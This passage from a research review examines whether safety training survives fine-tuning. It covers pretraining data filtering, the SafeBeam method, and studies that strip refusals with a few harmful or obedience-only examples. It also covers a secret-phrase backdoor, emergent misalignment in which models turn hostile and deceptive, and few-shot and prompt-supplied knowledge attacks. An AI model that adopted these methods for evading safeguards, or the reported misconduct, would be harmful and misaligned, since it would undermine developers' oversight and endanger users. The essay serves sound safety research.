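The studies described so far add good examples to the training data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also changed the harmful text already in it. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). For documents scored 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text to keep the facts and explain the harm. A web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why it was wrong. The researchers turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics involved, which they call moral education.

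Maini and colleagues also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages so that the model would learn to associate the tag with such text. Korbak and colleagues did something similar, but Maini and colleagues use the tag differently when the model writes. Their SafeBeam procedure keeps several possible continuations of an answer and at each step discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

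The models had 1.7 billion weights. After ordinary safety training they all looked equally good and complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which is about as benign as fine-tuning gets, and tried the harmful requests again:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
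| Only the safest documents | 43.8 |
| Safest documents plus rewritten ones | 33.6 |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The same plus warning tags, with SafeBeam | about 8 |

Training on only the safest text made the model worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the later work by Tice and colleagues, in which filtering did poorly compared with good examples. The tags also had to come early. When the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of the requests succeeded.

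For an open model, 20 per cent is probably a better guide than 8, because SafeBeam is applied when the model generates text, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it. A developer that keeps its weights can apply SafeBeam to every answer, so the study's best figure applies to closed models, even though Maini and colleagues released their model and data.

Several of the same researchers have since tested when to introduce this material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced it at the beginning, after 20 per cent of pretraining or after 60 per cent, and gave the models only safe text until then. Under ordinary generation, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and a model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the model that started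 at 20 per cent was the safest. Starting at the beginning was best only with SafeBeam, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. An earlier start also means more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate timing, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. The results don't clearly support a simple rule that earlier is better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn lessons about harm.

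### Do the values survive later fine-tuning?

The mathematics problems are a mild test. Tice and colleagues ran a longer test of the same kind, fine-tuning their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model, including the one trained on ordinary text, still chose the bad option about as often as before. Because this fine-tuning did little damage to any of the models, the test doesn't show that values from pretraining are more durable than values from post-training.

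Minder and colleagues also trained their models further. The advantage in values from starting early persisted, but resistance to jailbreaks disappeared unless they kept mixing safety examples into the new training. A developer can include such examples in its own updates but can't ensure that other people who train the model will do so.

Other work from 2026 suggests that tests on release day can miss such differences. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies abilities rather than values, reports that two models can perform a task equally well but lose the ability at very different rates under later training. The ability lasted longer when the model had seen the material during pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers taught models artificial systems of rules in different orders, then fine-tuned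 them on examples that followed the rules. Afterwards, none of the models broke the rules much in ordinary writing, but a targeted test of the probabilities they assigned to good and bad continuations still found a clear difference between the two training orders. These rule systems are very different from human values, but the result is a reason to doubt that similar behaviour means similar underlying training.

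Harmful fine-tuning is a much harder test, and none of the pretraining data protected models against it consistently. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on three small datasets in which people ask harmless questions about health, money or extreme sports and get subtly dangerous answers. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect. The model pretrained with good examples had been the best behaved of the four, but after training on bad financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

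O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's approach more directly by attacking two models from Maini and colleagues, a filtered one and its unfiltered counterpart. One attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. On average, versions of the filtered model resisted this only slightly better than versions of the unfiltered one. The filtered versions were also particularly vulnerable to a few-shot attack, which requires no training because the attacker just puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt. Both models resisted two other attacks fairly well, one that searches for strings of text that break a model's refusals and one that tampers with the model's internal activity.

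These results don't contradict those of Maini and colleagues, who fine-tuned on mathematics and never tried to make the models harmful. A school that adapts a model to teach arithmetic may well be safer if the model's pretraining included refusals and moral education. The same pretraining would probably do little to stop someone from fine-tuning the model on a few thousand harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering has a basic limit here, because a model doesn't need precise information to be rude or comply with a bad request, and it can learn to do either from a few examples. Giving instructions for making a pathogen does require precise information, and a few examples of compliance can't teach the biology to a model that never learned it.

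## Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tested how long dangerous biology knowledge stays out of a model once other people can retrain it. The result matters for the argument about building from scratch because people who adapt a finished model cannot change its pretraining data.

### Choosing what to remove

The researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons, which experts had collected for a benchmark called WMDP. A language model went through about 15,000 of these papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After pruning, 6,178 terms remained. A program then searched about 410 million pretraining documents for them. The 91.58 per cent of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data.

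A second stage can review the documents that the word list flags. On test documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, so that it could let harmless documents back in. Using both stages on all the training data added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training.

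The strong filter skips the second stage and removes every document the word list flags, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses both stages in midtraining, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents, compared with 9.36 per cent for the strong filter.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's biology section has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions, such as which viruses can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Guessing at random should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a completion test, in which the model never sees the four options together. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation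 of the question and count the most probable as its choice.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
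| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores on the completion test to about chance. Their multiple-choice scores stayed nine or ten points above chance, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the models were still good at guessing.

In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities. That is fair for the weak filter, but the strong one lowered scores by about half a point on average and by 1.7 points on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. This is still a small loss for removing a twelfth of the documents, and they concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

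Before any tampering, circuit breaking lowered scores on dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did. Unfiltered models with circuit breaking got slightly fewer multiple-choice questions right than the filtered models, but slightly more completion questions.

### How much fine-tuning the ignorance survives

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on closely related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models with circuit breaking returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small part of this training. The filtered models also learned, but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance, and they don't expect it to hold against an unlimited amount of good data. Earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer,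 so they estimate the improvement at more than tenfold.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. An organisation that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking without realising it, but a filtered model can't learn virology from documents that contain none.

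The attack was small in absolute terms. Its 305 million tokens were about 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion used in training. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount" and note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

The researchers put more hope in the scarcity of suitable text. WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Writing a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But the researchers don't know how good such a collection would have to be, and a state weapons programme may already employ people who could write it. Filtering looks much more useful against someone without expert help.

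### Doubts from experiments on medicine

Two later studies remove medical knowledge instead of weapons-related biology, because small models learn enough medicine for researchers to measure the effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses models with up to 1.8 billion weights to compare removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases keeps the rest of a page that mentions a disease in passing, and also removes medical facts from pages about other subjects.

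The largest model trained with whole documents removed predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. When words and phrases were removed instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, and compared filtering with an unlearning method, which tries to disrupt a finished model's handling of a subject. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing the unlearning, while undoing the finer filtering took 13 times as much.

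Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report an even quicker recovery. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text before training a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The fine-tuning used about 0.0005 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, whereas the models in the biology study were still behind after 0.055 per cent.

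The studies differ in subject, model size and what they count as recovery, and I suspect the last difference matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, which probably takes less text than learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. The tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may not carry over to other subjects or other measures.

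Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen the filter. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make medical text from some of the removed documents less likely. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.010 per cent of the number used in pretraining. The smallest model needed only three times as many as with filtering alone. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, though it harmed their medical knowledge more.

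O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they used a language model to rewrite the weapons-related papers with false information and added the results to midtraining. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but on others it tended to raise the models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Some evidence also comes from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, with sizes up to 3 billion weights. Models with at least 35 million weights got worse at viral proteins but not at others.

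### Supplying the missing knowledge

Someone who wants help from a filtered model may be able to put the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

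Circuit breaking did prevent this, because it interferes with how a model processes the material, wherever the material comes from. Models with both safeguards also resisted the attacks best overall. But no defence tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

They reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single abstract, but it is less convincing for a system that searches hundreds of papers and combines what it finds. The test didn't cover such a system because it always supplied the passage with the answer.

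A closed developer could make use of the same weakness by training a model without the dangerous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and connecting the two only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. A developer that releases the weights cannot control what other people connect to the model.

### Knowledge and tendencies

The success with biology seems to clash with the finding by Maini and colleagues that training on only the safest text could make a model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, but they suspect that this applies only to tendencies, such as rudeness, willingness to comply with harmful requests, or loyalty to a set of principles. Scientific and engineering facts, by contrast, are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so if those documents are missing,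 a model can't easily work the facts out from the rest. The hypothesis is therefore that filtering gives lasting protection against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted tendencies.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can still recognise questions it should refuse. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions hardly more often. They think the filtered model only had to tell unfamiliar material from familiar material, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic.

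This fits the hypothesis, but the model trained without whole medical documents learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other might have trouble.

O'Brien and colleagues present the hypothesis as speculation. It rests partly on comparing studies that used different models and attacks. A cleaner test would filter facts from one copy of the training data and bad conduct from another, then attack the two resulting models in the same way. Some dangers are also hard to classify as either knowledge or conduct. Breaking into a computer takes some specialised knowledge, but it also takes programming skill and persistence, which developers want their models to have. OpenAI encountered this problem when it tested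 one of its own open-weight models.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the larger version of the model as an attacker might, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are of little use in judging what a model could do after someone retrained it. The researchers assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

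Fine-tuning brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left general ability intact. The researchers then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared both copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, using a version that doesn't refuse for biology. They also compared the biology copy with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

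The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity copy barely improved, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model got through the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. If the missing ingredient was general ability, leaving security documents out of the training data wouldn't protect against a later model that had overcome those problems.

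OpenAI's threshold for serious concern is a "High" capability rating, which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

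Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They probably underestimated what the other models could do, so gpt-oss may have added even less to the existing danger than the scores suggest. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since a better-prepared attacker might make it more capable. They mention that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might also add capability, but they didn't try it.

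Comparing each model with the last one also does not rule out a gradual rise in danger, because a series of small increases in capability could still add up to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Their conclusion applies to a model from 2025, and they thought even small open models might reach the "High" rating if progress continued at a similar pace.

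### Filtering by closed developers

OpenAI first built filters to remove hazardous text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for GPT-4o, a closed model. It later reused them on the training data for gpt-oss, whose weights it released, and also cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

To check whether the halving had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been cut in the same way. After training refusals out of both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no clear effect.

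That doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents, whereas half of a large biology collection still contains a lot of biology. The two OpenAI models also weren't a matched pair, and the comparison didn't test the weapons filters. But the comparison does show that a developer can filter its data without measurably reducing what the model knows.

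Rathi and Radford, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had published by mid-2025. They found several mentions of filtering harmful material, but no developer said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect. They attribute the secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

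"Filtering" can also mean different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from a model's pretraining data, and says that filtering aimed at individual harms will come later. A reader worried about weapons would therefore learn little from being told only that the developer filters its data for safety.

A closed developer has good reason to remove dangerous knowledge from its training data even though it controls access to the model. Filters on a service sometimes miss a jailbreak, and a model that lacks the knowledge has less to reveal when they do. But outsiders can't search a closed model's training data for dangerous documents that remain, or try fine-tuning the knowledge back in without the provider's permission. With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data for documents that the filtering missed. The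 project does have to decide whether to publish the documents it removed too.

But a fully open project hasn't necessarily left the material out. O'Brien and colleagues gave the same biology questions to several released models. After they dropped the multiple-choice questions that were easily guessed, the base version of OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model with published training data, scored 58 per cent on the rest. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public but whose training data is not, scored 65, and the researchers' own unfiltered model scored 43. Part of the difference reflects how much training each model had, but OLMo 2's score shows that it had still learned much of what the filter was designed to remove.

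## How fine-tuning removes safety training

Refusals may be all that stops a model from sharing dangerous information it has learned. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that little further training was needed to remove those refusals. They retrained two models that were current at the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed, so they could change it only by uploading examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained the other model, a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, themselves.

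To measure the effect, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the percentage of answers rated 5, so answers that were only partly harmful don't count toward it.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent with ten examples and to about 80 per cent with fifty. Using a hundred examples added little for either model. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

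Keeping the weights private gave no protection here, and the closed model lost more of its safety from ten examples than the open-weight one. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data let all the harmful examples through. The researchers then wrote ten conversations that contained nothing harmful and only encouraged the model to be obedient. GPT-4, which had flagged all the openly harmful examples, flagged none of these. Fine-tuning on them raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 87 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 per cent for Llama 2.

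Testing the fine-tuned model can also miss the damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent without the phrase and 63.3 per cent with it. They reported their results to OpenAI before publishing, so OpenAI might now block the same training data.

Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) also used ten harmful examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024. Afterwards the models refused only 25 to 33 per cent of the harmful requests in three standard test sets. As the previous section described, OpenAI's own researchers brought refusals close to zero in gpt-oss, a model from 2025. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only closed model that outsiders retrained in these experiments, so the results don't show whether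 a provider's current checks would stop the same attack.

### Benign fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also trained both models on public collections of ordinary examples, which people use to make models more helpful. The table shows the harmfulness rate, as a percentage, before and after this training. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt.

| Ordinary training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
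|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, first collection | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| General instructions, second collection | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Questions about images | not tested | not tested | 0 | 18.8 |

The damage was much smaller than from harmful examples, but it could affect people who don't know they are taking a risk. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who adapts a model to teach high-school students, trusts the original safety training and never tests the result. They suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that examples in which an assistant always does as it is told may teach it to put helpfulness ahead of caution. Refusals fell more for requests about malware and fraud than for some other kinds in both models, perhaps because their safety training had covered those subjects less well.

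Mixing safety examples into the new training data helped, but in every case the model was still less safe than before the fine-tuning. With 100 safety examples added to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23 per cent instead of 91.8. With 500 added to the first collection of general instructions, it was 19.7 per cent instead of 31.8, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. A provider could add such examples to every customer's training data.

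Benign fine-tuning doesn't always do this much harm. In a later study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 and an early version of Gemma on three narrower tasks. Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 23.4 per cent after training to summarise conversations and 15.4 per cent after training to write database queries, but only to 3.3 per cent after training on mathematics. Gemma's rate started at 1.8 per cent and never went above 2.9 per cent.

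Fine-tuning on mathematics did far more damage to the small models that Maini and colleagues tested. The harm depends on both the model and the task, and I don't think anyone could have predicted these numbers. A hospital or school that adapts a model should therefore test its own copy, even if the original did well and the new training data look harmless.

### One bad habit can spread

A model that has merely lost its refusals does harm only when someone makes a harmful request. A model with emergent misalignment, the spread of bad conduct that Tice and colleagues saw in their models, can also harm people who asked for nothing harmful.

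Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Their best-known case, described in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), involved models that learned only to write insecure code. Afterwards, without any jailbreak, the models expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice about life and behaved deceptively in matters unrelated to programming.

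Researchers have since found similar effects in other settings. Gulati and Raval cite models that learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards on seemingly harmless tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. They also cite cases where trying to make a model unlearn one narrow concept worsened its behavior on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues point to work that found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training, so a developer could cause it by accident.

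Tice and colleagues mention evidence that bad behaviour spreads less if the training data give the model an explicit reason for it. This suggests that a model learns more from a bad answer than how to give that answer. It may also learn what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and the stated reason gives it a different explanation for the example. Tice and colleagues count this technique, which is used in the later stages of training, among the best current defences. Their own attempt to prevent the effect through pretraining failed. For this problem, the evidence so far favours late measures over early ones.

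Gulati and Raval studied Google's Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights that takes pictures as well as text. They call such models agents because robots and other machines may use them, although the tests only asked the model to answer questions. They trained it on photographs of faces, each paired with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then tested it with 150 text prompts and 250 questions about everyday pictures, all on other subjects. Another AI model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only the worst of three answers to each question, which makes the scores higher than those of a typical answer, but they found the same trends with averages.

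On the questions about pictures, the original model scored 1 and the retrained model scored 71. With text alone, the retrained model scored 41. When the training could adjust fewer of the model's parameters, the picture score was about 39 but the text score stayed at about 1, so testing that version only with text would have missed the problem.

I would be cautious about concluding that the misconduct was broad. The bad answers that Gulati and Raval print are often stereotypes about people in the pictures, so part of the gap between pictures and text may come from what the model learned to do with photographs rather than from a general change in its behavior. The paper also gives the same score, 39.12, for a different experiment in which only a tenth of the training data was harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

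Further training on harmless answers repaired much of the damage. It worked better than adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered, but neither method removed the bad behaviour completely.

### A thin layer over old abilities

Researchers have three main explanations for why safety training is so easy to remove. One is that fine-tuning leaves a model's old abilities in place and only adds a small change on top, which Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call a wrapper in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They studied this in very small models whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either built the abilities in or taught them with artificial strings of letters.

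In one experiment, a model could already count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the new letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one. The model could then get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding that number. If *f*(*x*) is the old count for a string *x* and *q* is the fixed difference, the model needs to compute only:

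*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) + *q*

The old ability is *f*, and the wrapper is *g*. From the outside, the model seems to have lost one ability and gained another, but it fails on strings where the difference isn't *q*.

Jain and colleagues could often bring back the old ability by removing a few weights or artificial neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on some of the original data also worked. They could even read the old answer from the model's internal activity without changing the model. They found the same pattern in language models trained on simple stories.

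This is good evidence about small models, because the researchers changed the models and observed the result. The idea that refusal training in a large model is also a wrapper rests on analogy, and Laubrock's results suggest that post-training can change a model more deeply than a wrapper would.

If the account is right, developers have a good reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, since there would be none under the wrapper to uncover. They have less reason to rely on instilling good values early, because an attacker's fine-tuning should also add a wrapper, this time over good conduct. The good tendencies might remain underneath, but users would see the bad behaviour. That would explain why good examples in pretraining gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

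### Safety in the first few words

Another explanation, from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama 2 began 96.1 per cent of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A base model with no safety training can look almost as safe as a safety-trained one if its answers start with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin like that don't go on to help. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by making such openings more likely and changing nothing else.

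Some simple probability shows why the shortcut works in tests. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it finishes one it has started. If safety training reduces the first probability to nearly zero, the product is nearly zero too, even if the second is still 1. The model then almost never gives the harmful answer in a test, but it would still finish one that has already been started.

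To check for the shortcut in real models, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base versions, token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. On harmful answers, most of the difference was in the first few tokens. Once an answer had started to comply, the chat models went on to produce harmful text more than half the time.

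Harmful fine-tuning also changed the first few tokens of a response most, and six rounds of adjustment were enough to raise Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The change in the opening tokens might only accompany whatever causes the harm, so the researchers altered the training procedure to strongly discourage changes to the first five tokens while allowing changes to later ones. Harmful fine-tuning then left Llama 2 with a harmfulness rate of 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9, and Gemma with 1.9 instead of 81.6. The models still learned ordinary tasks about as well as before, apart from a small loss for Llama 2 in mathematics. A provider could impose this procedure on every customer, but an attacker who has the weights has no reason to use it.

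The opening words can't be the whole explanation, however. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on answers that start to comply and then turn into refusals. The new version resisted several kinds of jailbreak much better and lost less of its safety in benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove its safety training. This training might work better if a developer included it from the start of post-training. Qi and colleagues couldn't try that because Meta, unlike the developer of a fully open model, hasn't published its post-training process. They had to add their examples to the finished model instead.

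*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models can still detect harmful text long after the point where they would normally have refused. It reports that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer gets longer. The difference is clearest when the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn is inserted partway through the answer, and much less clear in the answer's ordinary words.

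Post-training doesn't have to be shallow, either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in carefully ordered stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the effect was still 2.7 times as strong. If shallow training is the problem, developers can address it late in training, so this explanation gives little support to the idea that safety must be built in from the start.

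Asif and Amiri found patterns of internal activity that accompany refusals and tracked them while a model learned from ten harmful examples. As training continued, harmful requests activated the patterns less, the patterns shifted, and the model complied more often. The researchers conclude that the new training acts directly on the patterns behind refusals, so ordinary forgetting doesn't fully explain why the model refuses less.

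Those measurements are correlational, but Asif and Amiri also tested a training method that penalises changes to the patterns. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 then complied with only about 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests, compared with roughly 70 per cent after standard fine-tuning. The models also learned less, and Llama 3.1's accuracy in mathematics was 67 per cent instead of 76. Protecting the opening words and protecting the internal patterns both work, but neither result shows that its explanation is the only right one, because any restriction that keeps a model from learning to comply would preserve its refusals.

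### Drifting back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the account that most favours early training. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that post-training pulls a model away from what it learned in pretraining and further training lets it spring back.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the less space it needs to store it, so compression measures how well the model has learned a dataset. Suppose that a model has learned a very large dataset, such as its pretraining text, and a small one, such as its safety training. It then gets a little training on something else. According to their theorem, its grasp of both datasets gets worse, but the small one suffers faster, roughly in proportion to how much smaller it is. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs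 joined end to end:

*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's output moves from that dataset, and *F* is the strength of the disturbance. The same force pulls on both springs, so the stiffer one stretches less. Likewise, the model's output moves about a hundredth as far from a dataset that is a hundred times larger.

Tice and colleagues, for example, trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and then on about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 138 to 1. By the formula, a disturbance that moved these models one unit away from their pretraining text would move them about 138 units away from the example dialogues. This is a rough illustration, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor and the 4 billion tokens don't include the preference training.

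The behaviour of the same models doesn't follow the ratio very well. The theorem ignores the order in which a model sees its data, but the order seems to matter a lot. The short extra stage of good examples made up less than 0.1 per cent of all the training tokens, yet it almost completely stopped the base model from making bad choices. Benign fine-tuning used nearly a fifth as many tokens as the supervised post-training but hardly changed the post-trained models' choices, whereas an elastic model might have drifted back towards its base version. These results don't refute the formula, which describes how well a model predicts text rather than which option it picks in a dilemma, but they do suggest that counting tokens is a poor way to predict behaviour.

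Ji and colleagues' own experiments are more favourable to the theory. In one set, they saved versions of three Llama models at successive points in fine-tuning, then tested whether a later version learned to imitate an earlier one more easily than the reverse. Imitating the earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

In another set of experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on a smaller number of bad ones. The models that had seen more good examples started out better but got worse faster, and then the decline levelled off. They interpret the fast decline as the model reverting towards its pretrained state, and the levelling off as a sign that it has nearly reached it.

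They also found that the early decline was faster in larger models (they compared versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. If that holds at larger scales, safety training would become more fragile as models grow, and putting good values into pretraining would become more important. Tice and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect pretraining to matter more in bigger models.

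I find this part of the evidence less convincing. The bad examples directly train the model towards bad behaviour, so a fast decline may only mean that the model learns quickly, and larger models generally learn faster from few examples. The comparisons of size and amount of pretraining are also correlational, since they use existing models that also differ in ability. To separate springing back from learning, researchers could train the model on neutral data, such as text unrelated to safety, and see whether it still moves towards its pretrained behaviour.

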